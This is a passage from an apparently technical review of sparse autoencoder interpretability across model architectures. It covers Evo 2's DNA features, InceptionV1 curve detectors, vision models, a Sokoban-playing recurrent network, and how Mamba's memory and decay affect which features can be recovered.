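The SAE has 32,768 features for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Like the crosscoders, it uses Top-k over a batch. An average of 64 features are active per token, but the SAE can use more on a complicated stretch of DNA than on a simple one. Goodfire also tried the older ReLU version, but Top-k had a lower training loss and its features looked equally clear.

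Brixi and colleagues report training the SAE on 1 billion activation vectors, split evenly between prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals). The prokaryotic half came from 2,752 complete genomes and the eukaryotic half from gene-rich regions of 16 species. They trained a second SAE on eukaryotic DNA alone. They report how often and how strongly the features activate, but not the reconstruction error or how much the SAE worsens Evo 2's predictions.

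### Starting from the concept

Mukherjee explains in a blog post on Evo 2 that language models can't describe DNA features from examples, because neither they nor experienced biologists can tell what a string of nucleotides means by reading it. Goodfire and Arc therefore started with a known concept and searched for its features, a method they call contrastive feature search.

One can find candidate features for coding sequences, the parts of DNA that specify proteins, by subtracting each feature's average strength at non-coding positions from its average at coding positions and selecting the features with the largest differences. The Qwen team found toxicity features in a similar way. This method excludes a feature for bacterial DNA in general, because it is equally strong at coding and non-coding positions.

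For human genes, Brixi and colleagues used a stricter score. Eukaryotic genes consist of exons, which the cell keeps in the final RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. The team added up each feature's strength inside the chosen element and subtracted three times its total strength outside. A feature with a total strength of 100 inside introns and 20 outside would score 40. They took the 20 highest-scoring features in each of 50 segments of human chromosome 1, inspected the most frequent ones by eye and chose one for each element.

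This procedure finds features for concepts that biologists already have. It does not show what the other features in the dictionary represent, or how many of them represent anything.

### The F1 score

To measure how well a feature matches an annotation, the team treated it as a yes-or-no detector that marks every base (nucleotide) where its strength is above zero. Precision is the share of marked bases that belong to the element. Recall is the share of the element's bases that the feature marks. F1 combines the two:

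F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is active on 100 bases, 80 of them coding, in a sequence with 160 coding bases, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

| Feature | Concept | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding sequence | Annotated coding bases |
| f/28339 | Intron | Annotated intron bases |
| f/1050 | Start of an exon | The first 25 bases of an exon that follows an intron |
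| f/25666 | End of an exon | The last base of an exon before an intron |
| f/24278 | Harmful mutation in a gene | Any activity in the 100 bases after the mutation |

Brixi and colleagues scored the first four on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons. They plot the F1 scores in the supplement but do not state the values in the text. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public tool for browsing bacterial genomes, also describes many features as having very high F1 scores without giving the numbers.

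The scores would not be comparable in any case. F1 is a rescaled version of the Jaccard similarity J from Nagaraj's study, equal to 2J / (1 + J), and like J it depends on how common the target is. If introns make up 90% of the bases in a gene, a useless feature that is active on every base scores 0.95 as an intron detector. The same feature would score almost zero as a detector of exon ends, which are one base each. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be poor for introns but impressive for exon ends.

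The team chose the first 25 bases as the target for f/1050 after seeing where the feature was active, and choosing a target this way can also inflate the feature's score.

### Tests that go beyond overlap

The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) treats overlap with annotations as indirect evidence, since SAE features for DNA often split one biological concept or merge several. It recommends virtual perturbation, in which researchers change the sequence and check whether the feature responds as expected from its label.

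Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into human coding sequences and looked for features in the eukaryotic SAE that responded to frameshifts, which change how the cell reads everything after them, and to premature stops, which cut the protein short. Three features ranked in the top 20 for both kinds of mutation but not for milder ones. The team chose one of the three, f/24278, and measured its accuracy on 500 separate sequences. Because each mutated sequence differs from its original only by the mutation, a feature can't succeed on this test just by recognising genes.

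The researchers also altered DNA sequences to test feature f/19746, which is active on prophages, viral genomes that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. The feature is also active on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between copies of a repeated sequence. Scrambling the viral pieces left the activity unchanged. Replacing each repeat with its own random sequence removed the activity, but replacing them all with the same random sequence removed it only for the first two viral pieces.

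The last result suggests that Evo 2 needs a few copies of a new repeat before it recognises the array. Brixi and colleagues conclude that the model associates the stored pieces with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. This conclusion is reasonable for CRISPR arrays, but the feature responds to whatever lies between regular repeats, including random DNA, which is a broader concept than "prophage".

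The exon and intron features matched the structure of a woolly mammoth gene, although the species was not in Evo 2's training data. This test is weaker than it sounds because the training data included the African elephant, from which the team also derived the mammoth's exon positions, and the methods section describes only one gene.

The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), words the overall claim more cautiously than the preprint. According to the preprint's abstract, Evo 2 learns "a breadth of biological features", while the *Nature* abstract describes it as learning representations "associated with" them.

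### An outside test of the prophage feature

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested feature f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The researchers smoothed and filtered the signal, then scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The feature averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's full activation vectors scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79.

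This is some of the best evidence for the dictionary, because one feature out of 32,768 did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the whole vector with labelled examples. The classifier still did better, so there is no reason to use the SAE just to find prophages. Lindsey and colleagues also found that several trained DNA models far outperformed versions with random weights, but nobody appears to have published that control for Evo 2's SAE.

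The same study shows that annotations are an imperfect standard. Across all the models tested, Lindsey and colleagues found 305 candidate prophages missing from the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely prophages, so some detections counted as errors are probably correct. But they judged 191 to be weak signals, other kinds of mobile DNA or unlikely to be viral. Brixi and colleagues had found f/19746 active in unannotated regions containing genes typical of prophages, and took this as a sign that features could improve genome annotation. The later results suggest that most such regions are not prophages.

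### A broader benchmark on human DNA

The prophage result concerns a single feature that the team chose as a good example. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports a broader set of 55 tests based on human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of the tests, and in 26 of those 42 the F1 score was above 0.7.

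Raw activations are a weak baseline, since superposition predicts that individual entries in the activation vector will be hard to interpret. A large dictionary also has an advantage if the search takes the best match for each concept, because it has more features to choose from. A classifier on the whole vector, like the one in the prophage test, would be a stronger baseline.

The workshop study found the most interpretable features in intermediate layers, which seems to conflict with Goodfire's choice of layer 26 out of 32. Goodfire chose its layer by inspection, while the workshop study used scores on human annotations, so both could be right about different features.

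SAEs trained on several species and on longer sequences also recovered human features better. An SAE processes one position at a time, so longer sequences can help only if each position's vector contains information from distant DNA. Layer 26's inner filter reaches back only 128 nucleotides, so any information its SAE recovers about more distant DNA must have entered the residual stream in earlier layers, through long convolutions or attention.

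### The difficulty of steering

These results don't show that editing a feature changes the DNA that Evo 2 generates. Goodfire reports "early signs of life" in steering the model towards new protein structures, but calls this considerably more complex than steering a language model and gives no results. Brixi and colleagues list steering as future work. To design DNA with a particular pattern of accessible regions, they generated many sequences with Evo 2 and used other models to select among them.

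One possible difficulty is that genes are read in groups of three nucleotides. Adding the same direction at every position might make the model write a gene, but it can't specify where each group begins. Checking the result is also harder, since nobody can tell by reading a generated sequence whether it encodes the intended structure. Causal control is therefore much better established for Qwen3.5, where Ding and colleagues used SAE features to make this hybrid model refuse harmful requests.

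### The tree of life as a curved surface

Some of what Evo 2 has learned may not fit into single directions. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examines how the model represents phylogeny, the evolutionary relationships between species. Goodfire sampled random stretches of 4,000 nucleotides from more than 2,400 bacterial species and averaged the vectors after layer 24 to get one vector per species. Random sampling matters because the same gene has a similar sequence in related species, which would be enough to make their vectors similar.

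They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two species as the shortest path through these links. Such a path follows the curved surface, or manifold, on which the vectors lie, instead of cutting straight across it. The path lengths rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria.

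Much of this structure is fairly flat, so a linear map can capture it. Goodfire trained one to a ten-dimensional space in which similarity tracked evolutionary distance with a correlation of 0.98, or about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree left out of training. The ten dimensions held about 70% of the variance between species. Counts of sequences of up to four nucleotides predicted positions in this space with a correlation of about 0.9, so Evo 2 may recognise a species partly by something as simple as how often these sequences occur in its DNA.

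This is awkward for an SAE. Suppose, for example, that a model places the twelve months on a circle. An SAE could learn one feature per month, or four features pointing up, down, left and right, which rebuild every month exactly with at most two active at a time. Neither dictionary has a feature for the order of the months. The order is in the angles between directions, which a list of separately labelled features leaves out. For phylogeny, an SAE might similarly produce many features for groups of bacteria without showing how the groups are related.

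Goodfire concludes that SAEs do not capture manifolds well, but it did not test an SAE on phylogeny. It also analysed averages over many positions, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector at each position. The difficulty with manifolds is unlikely to be specific to convolution, since earlier researchers found that ordinary language models represent days and months as circles.

### Separating convolution from attention

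If the five attention layers are spread evenly through Evo 2, about four of them come before layer 26, so the features at that layer could depend on attention, convolution or both.

HyenaDNA, a much smaller model that uses Hyena operators without attention, avoids this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE on its third layer and found features for the short patterns where regulatory proteins bind to DNA. This is direct evidence that an SAE can find readable features in a purely convolutional model. But these patterns are only a few nucleotides long, so they are comparable to the simple token-level features that matched best between Mamba and Pythia.

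SAEs also work on DNA transformers. *Decode-gLM* reports features for more than 100 kinds of annotation in Nucleotide Transformer, and *Hidden State Genomics* covers all 24 layers of a later version. These models differ from Evo 2 in many ways besides their use of attention, so the results can't show whether convolution makes features easier or harder to recover.

A better comparison could use models that Ku and colleagues trained while designing StripedHyena 2. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with attention in every layer on the same 400 billion tokens of DNA as several convolutional hybrids. Both kinds of model take one nucleotide at a time, so the token-by-token matching that Wang and colleagues used for Mamba and Pythia would work without changes. However, the transformer predicted DNA less well, with a perplexity of 3.09 compared with 2.83 for the best hybrid, where 4 corresponds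 to guessing evenly among the four letters. A feature might be missing from the transformer only because that model had learned less about DNA, so it would be safer to compare the two at points in training where they predict equally well.

The public weights, *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, include only the mixed-species SAE for layer 26. To check Goodfire's impression that a convolutional layer had the best features, researchers would have to train new SAEs on the attention layers.

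## Image networks and a recurrent game player

Evo 2 mixes convolution with attention, so researchers can't tell from its dictionary how well SAEs work on convolution alone. Many image classifiers have no attention layers, which makes them a cleaner test. In one of them, an SAE recovered features that researchers had missed when studying individual neurons. In a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, SAEs added almost nothing to what researchers could read from the network's individual channels.

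### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

A convolutional image network slides small filters over a picture. Each layer outputs a vector for each position in the picture, and each entry in these vectors is called a channel. Researchers in the original mechanistic interpretability project examined the channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one by one, and called them neurons. The group they understood best was the curve detectors, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. But the group had no neurons for some orientations, and some neurons responded to unrelated things.

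In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers, using two to eight times as many features as channels. To test the curve features, Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others detected several of the orientations those neurons missed. The network was using combinations of neurons to detect these orientations.

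The SAE also split up neurons that responded to several things. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE replaced it mainly with three features: one for each orientation, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. In these, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. A stronger L1 penalty normally weakens features, so the strengthening of these two is good evidence that they are the real components.

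Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and its evidence consists of chosen examples, so it does not show what share of the dictionary's features are interpretable. InceptionV1 divides the last two of the five layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. In each of those two layers, Gorton trained on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. This assumption was partly wrong, because in a later SAE trained on all branches of one layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch in question. The curve features remain valid, but a dictionary for part of a layer will miss features that are spread over the rest. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread over several layers.

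A dictionary can also split a simple pattern such as a curve into many features, one for each orientation. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains a dictionary to use the activations for an image to reconstruct the activations for rotated copies of it. This groups the rotated versions of each feature into a family and reveals the feature's symmetry. For example, a curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector does so after half a turn.

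### One vector for each position

A researcher training an SAE on a convolutional network must first decide what counts as one vector. The usual choice is to make each position its own vector. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did this with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, after training it to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The network's last stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels, so each picture gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers.

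The alternative would be to flatten the grid into one vector of 37,632 numbers. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so a wheel should produce much the same vector wherever it appears. A dictionary shared across positions therefore needs only one direction for the wheel, while a dictionary trained on the flattened vector might need 49, one for each position.

The drawback is that no feature can describe a pattern across positions unless the network has already collected it into one vector. If a row of windows crosses four positions, a window feature is active four times, but the dictionary doesn't record that the four belong together. Sharma therefore tested features by suppressing them at their strongest position alone and, separately, at all 49 positions. Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several positions and features.

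People usually interpret an image feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This is a problem in late layers, where each vector depends on a large part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that the method works only for spatially localized features, since the patch may not contain whatever activated the feature. Some of Sharma's features were also mixed, such as one that was mostly active on the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes on the area around the engine. The SAE explained 99.8% of the variance, but it had more than ten features per channel, so this is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

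Taking neighbouring positions as input to the encoder partly solves this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an SAE whose encoder is a small convolution, while the decoder still uses one dictionary for all positions. If the convolution covers a single position, this is an ordinary SAE. A wider encoder can use the surrounding positions to determine which features are active, but each learned direction still describes only one position, so the row of windows would remain four separate activations.

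### Convolutional networks and transformers under one protocol

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet50) and three vision transformers (ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP). They used the same pictures for all five networks and treated each position as a separate vector. This gave 49 vectors per picture for ConvNeXt and 196 for DINOv2, so the dictionaries did not all train on the same amount of data.

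At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the vectors of ConvNeXt and all three transformers better than older dictionary methods did, but they were less stable. When Fel and colleagues changed only the seed of a Top-k SAE on DINOv2 and paired features one to one, the average cosine similarity was 0.54. Their graphs for the other models show the same tradeoff between reconstruction and stability. Instability is therefore not specific to language models or to attention.

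The archetypal SAE is designed to make learned directions more stable across training runs. It requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised stability to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for Top-k. Some of the gain in stability may come from the published code starting each direction at one of the cluster centres, which would give runs the same starting point if they used the same centres.

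The researchers' clearest figures by architecture come from testing whether the dictionary contains the directions the classifier uses. For each class, they found the dictionary direction most similar to the final layer's direction for that class. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match for every class.

| Model | Type | Top-k, 512 features | Top-k, 32,000 features | Relaxed archetypal, 32,000 features |
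|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.132 | 0.294 | 0.501 |

With 32,000 features, the transformer's Top-k score falls between the two convolutional networks' scores, so the type of architecture does not predict the result. The scores are also not quite comparable, because the chance level depends on the size of the vectors. The best of 32,000 random directions would score about 0.09 for ConvNeXt's 2,048-dimensional vectors and about 0.15 for DINOv2's 768-dimensional ones. If the ViT's vectors also have 768 dimensions, its dictionary and ConvNeXt's both score roughly twice the chance level. Changing the type of SAE made a larger difference than changing the network.

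A second test used pictures assembled from four objects to check whether each kind of object had its own feature. Top-k SAEs scored 0.815 on ResNet50 and between 0.814 and 0.833 on the three transformers, while the relaxed archetypal version scored 0.94 to 0.96 on all four. The top-k scores are only slightly better than the 0.80 that always answering "absent" would earn, since each picture contains four of 20 possible objects. The test pooled activations over the whole picture, so it does not check the practice of treating positions separately.

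Fel and colleagues did not compare how interpretable the features are in each architecture. Their examples, such as a feature active on barbers but not their customers, all come from DINOv2.

### SAEs on a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It is a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a grid matching the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 channels for every square and updates them three times per move.

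The researchers first trained linear probes to predict future moves from the network's activations. One probe predicted which direction a box would later leave each square, with an F1 score of 86.4%. Editing the activations along the probe's directions changed the agent's moves accordingly in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when any workable alternative direction counted. The network therefore holds a plan that influences its behaviour.

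They then trained Top-k SAEs on the 32 channel values for each square, with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had readable features. The table compares F1 scores, in percent, for last-layer SAE features, single channels and, for moves, linear probes.

| Concept | Single channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
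| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 | |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8 | 90.7 | |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The dictionaries added little. Every readable SAE feature the team identified already had its own channel, and for the four moves the SAE features scored 5.9 points lower on average than the channels. A probe trained on all the channels did about as well as a single channel.

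The rows for solved and unsolved squares use the same channel, which is positive for one concept and negative for the other. The SAE represents the two concepts as separate features, which makes a list of concepts easier to read but adds no information beyond the channel's sign.

The comparison is narrow because the team chose features by visual inspection and scored them on concepts that have dedicated channels in the last layer. It doesn't rule out useful SAE features for more obscure concepts. It also covers single squares rather than plans, which are paths across many squares.

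### Reading the plan from channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gave a later and more detailed account of the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 75, using neither SAEs nor probes to represent the plan. They call 59 of the labelled channels "path channels", of which 20 represent the future paths of boxes, 10 represent the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will move right.

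To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move.

| Edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action | 99.7% |
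| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The difference for boxes is within the margin of error, but for the agent the channels clearly did better than the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because individual channels represent the plan, the researchers could read the planning mechanism from the weights. The convolution filter between two channels is a small grid of numbers, and many of these filters shift activity by one square. With a box at the left end of a row, an idealised "box right" channel would go from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0) and then (1, 1, 1, 0) as the plan grows. Other filters extend the path backwards from the target. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and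 erase it, and competing directions suppress one another until one remains. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network, trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 40 by 40 level.

The same analysis with SAE features would be harder. The network's gates act on each channel separately, so a feature that combines several channels would not pass through them as a unit. The channel account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no label. Many channels also store information a square or two away from the part of the board it describes, so an SAE that processes squares separately could receive information about different squares in one vector. The team found the same kinds of mechanism in four networks trained from other seeds.

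### When features already have their own units

InceptionV1 and the Sokoban network are both convolutional and apply nonlinear functions to each channel separately, but an SAE revealed new features in InceptionV1 and almost none in the Sokoban network. The most likely reason is that InceptionV1 has more superposition, since it has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs and so has many more patterns to represent than channels. The Sokoban network needs to represent only a few facts about each square, such as whether it is a target and which way a box will leave it, and 96 channels can hold most of them separately.

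Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a way to measure this. They train an SAE, compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and estimate the number of features per neuron as

ψ = F / N, with F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of neurons. If four features have equal shares in a layer of two neurons, F is 4 and ψ is 2, so the features must share neurons. With two features with equal shares, ψ is 1.

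In compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, ψ was at most 1. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the inputs to these networks are not sparse enough for superposition to help. They did not test the Sokoban network, but its cleanly organized channels fit this pattern. In image networks, including ResNet-18, training on images altered to fool the network could raise or lower ψ. It tended to rise on simple tasks with ample capacity and fall on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The amount of superposition can therefore vary widely within one architecture.

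A low ψ does not guarantee that individual channels are interpretable. Two features in a layer of two channels could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are orthogonal, so there is no superposition, but each channel responds to both features, and an SAE could still separate them. An SAE is redundant only when each feature also aligns with a single channel.

An SAE's usefulness therefore depends more on whether a network's features share units or have their own than on whether the network is convolutional or recurrent. A researcher can check this by comparing SAE features with the best single channels, as the Sokoban team did. Evo 2 seems closer to InceptionV1, since its SAE features were usually more interpretable than its raw activations.

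## Architectural differences that change which features can be recovered

The contrast between InceptionV1 and the Sokoban network suggests that broad labels such as "convolutional" or "recurrent" are poor predictors of what a dictionary will recover. Narrower differences may predict this better. Compared with a transformer like Pythia, Mamba has a fixed-size memory, lets old information fade, processes each channel separately inside its blocks, multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate, and may have different outliers. Most of these differences concern the recurrent state or the inside of a block, but researchers have trained most dictionaries on the residual stream.

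### Fixed memory

According to *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Mamba-130M has 24 blocks with 1,536 channels each and 16 numbers per channel. Its recurrent state therefore holds 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, however long the text is. For each token, Pythia-160M stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each in all 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers in total. Its stored keys and values match the size of Mamba-130M's state after 32 tokens and are 64 times as large after 2,048 tokens.

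*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved that a fixed-size state limits the length of the strings a model can copy, while a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. The paper also found that pretrained transformers were far better than SSMs at copying and retrieving information from the context.

A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ strings, which limits how much of the input it can retain. This limit is very loose for Mamba-130M. A token from its vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so one usable bit per number in the state would be enough to store about 38,000 tokens. A tighter constraint is that each write has an address, the vector Bₜ, of only 16 numbers. At most 16 addresses in a block can be perpendicular to each other, so any further write must overlap with earlier ones unless those have faded. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*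 (2025), a survey, gives address sizes of 64 to 256 for Mamba-2.

A model with limited memory can store features with more overlap or discard more of them. More overlap would make every feature of the state harder to separate from the others. If the model instead discarded more features, the remaining ones would stay easy to separate, but the dictionary would have no features for the discarded information.

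When very small recurrent networks have to hold inputs for longer, they mostly keep fewer features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes recurrent networks that have to output each input feature after a fixed delay. With a delay of τ steps, a network has to hold every feature it keeps at τ + 1 different ages. At delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, networks with a state of two numbers kept 5, 3, 2 and 1 features. The state therefore held 5, 6, 6 and 4 feature-age pairs, and overlap stayed roughly constant.

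Large models may behave differently. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) argues that a model can be unable to forget when its state is too large. Old writes would then accumulate and overlap.

The best evidence on what Mamba loses from real text comes from Hossain and colleagues, who had a second Mamba reconstruct passages from the first one's state. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, reconstructions by the 130M model scored 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. In news text of 256 tokens, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of tokens in the names of organisations. For the 1.4B model, these figures fell to 22.7% and 12.3%. Random sequences of numbers were almost unrecoverable, scoring 0.5 at 256 tokens.

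When a reconstructed number was wrong, most of its characters were usually wrong too, as when 42 became 57. The state seems to preserve that a number was present but not which one. It may have lost the value, or another number in the same passage may have interfered. Counting how often the wrong number occurs elsewhere in the passage would help distinguish these explanations.

The omission rates may also overstate how selective the memory is. The decoder is a language model, so it can fill in a missing "the" from the surrounding words but not a missing "42". Hossain and colleagues found that omissions rose with how unpredictable a passage was, which fits this explanation. They acknowledge that some omissions may be due to the decoder rather than Mamba's state.

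Mohan and colleagues argue that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. They report that disturbing the dimensions they consider sensitive to the step size Δ raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 394% on factual prompts. However, that figure is for one of the nine relations they tested, and the average increase is about 198%. In their steering experiments, the sensitive dimensions also made up 668 of the layer's 768, so damage from disturbing them is weak evidence that only a few subspaces matter.

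At a given token, the residual stream may be missing some information that is still in the model's recurrent state. This is more likely than greater overlap between features in the stream, which is equally wide in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M.

Wang and Reid (2026) observed this directly in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They used a Jacobian lens, which uses average gradients to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely later on. In one example, they asked Mamba-2 what lies across the northern border of the US state that has the Space Needle. In one block, "Seattle" was the recurrent state's top word from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every block during "its northern border", then ranked first again at the end. A residual-stream SAE could therefore have a Seattle feature that switches off and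 on again, without showing where the information was in between.

This pattern did not hold on another prompt, where the concept "May" became readable in the stream but never in the state. In lists of 80 words, Wang and Reid could read an average of 7.5 earlier words from Mamba-1's state and 6.7 from Mamba-2's, compared with 2.1 from Pythia's residual stream. But Pythia can also keep the words in its stored keys and values, which the lens did not cover.

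### Decay and the age of a feature

A write to the recurrent state shrinks with each later token, and the effect on an SAE's dictionary depends on whether all parts of the write shrink at the same rate. Suppose a token writes (4, 4) into two numbers of the state. If both keep 80% of their value at each step, the write is about (2.05, 2.05) after three tokens. Its direction is unchanged, so the same SAE feature would activate at about half the strength, and that activation could come from either an old, strong write or a recent, weak one.

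Decay in a state-space model can change the direction of stored information as well as its strength. Suppose the model writes (4, 4) to two numbers in its state, and each step keeps 90% of the first and 50% of the second. After three steps the result is about (2.92, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.82 with the original write. A sparse autoencoder might then need several features for the same content, depending on how long ago it was written. If both numbers decayed at the same rate, only the strength would change. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* describes Mamba-2 as having one decay rate per head and the original Mamba as having one per channel. Changes in strength should therefore be the main problem within a Mamba-2 head, and changes in direction should be the main problem in the original Mamba.

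Some evidence from small networks supports the second effect. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists findings on linear recurrent networks, including that a feature's representation moves along an ordered path as it ages. Nonlinear networks can also drop old features abruptly. Mamba's state update cannot do this through a fixed decay, but it can approximate it with a large step size.

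In language models, how much a piece of information fades depends on more than its age. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked for the object of one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list and lowest for those in the middle.

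The advantage for recent statements follows from decay, and it shrank when the researchers inserted random tokens before the question. To explain the advantage for early statements, they multiplied each channel's decay factors over the whole list and classed a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its numbers would keep at least 70% of their original strength. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. The researchers then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to random channels had little effect.

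Decay rates can differ greatly between channels. The longest lists have about 512 tokens, and a number that keeps 70% of its strength over that distance has an average decay factor of about 0.9993 per token. A factor of 0.99 would leave less than 1%. Two channels with these factors would retain a recent token almost equally, but their strengths for the first token would differ by a factor of about 120. The same content can therefore have quite different directions in the state depending on how long ago it appeared.

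The text also affects how fast the model forgets. Airlangga and colleagues found that repeating the same verb throughout the list made the model forget more, which they attribute to a larger step size. A dictionary of the state therefore could not correct for how long ago information entered the state just by counting tokens.

Selectivity is not necessary for the early advantage, because *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports it in older, non-selective SSMs on an artificial task. Hossain and colleagues report in their text up to six times more omissions at the start of a passage than at the end, but their caption for the corresponding graph describes more errors at later positions, so their results on position are harder to use.

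These studies measured memory rather than dictionary features. Mohan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between token position and features from their SAE, but position in the text is not the same as time since a write, and their SAE compresses its input instead of expanding it. A better test would track one state feature after a known write and compare its strength with the product of the decay factors since then.

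### Channels as preferred axes

The coordinate axes of a vector space are special only if something in the network distinguishes them from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and gives the transformer's residual stream as an example of a space without one. In principle, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model computes. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

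The inside of a Mamba block resembles an MLP in this respect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso explain that the short convolution has a different filter for each channel, and that the nonlinearity and the gate also act channel by channel. A rotation would mix channels with different filters and decay rates, which would change the computation. Decay also favors aligning features with channels during training, because a feature confined to one channel is less exposed to the rotation in the (4, 4) example.

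If features align with channels, an SAE trained inside the block might add little to reading the channels directly, as in the Sokoban network. But *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that features often don't align with a privileged basis, and a block with more features than channels would still need superposition.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the residual stream directly in 12 models, including three sizes of Mamba. They recorded the models' responses to 627 sentences. For each number in one model's residual stream, they found the most similar number in another's and measured the correlation on new sentences. Then they randomly rotated one of the streams and repeated the search. A rotation preserves all distances between vectors, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same.

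With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. Their correlation was still far below that of the best rotation found. The pattern was very similar in Mamba and the transformers, so this result gives no reason to expect residual-stream dictionaries to differ between them.

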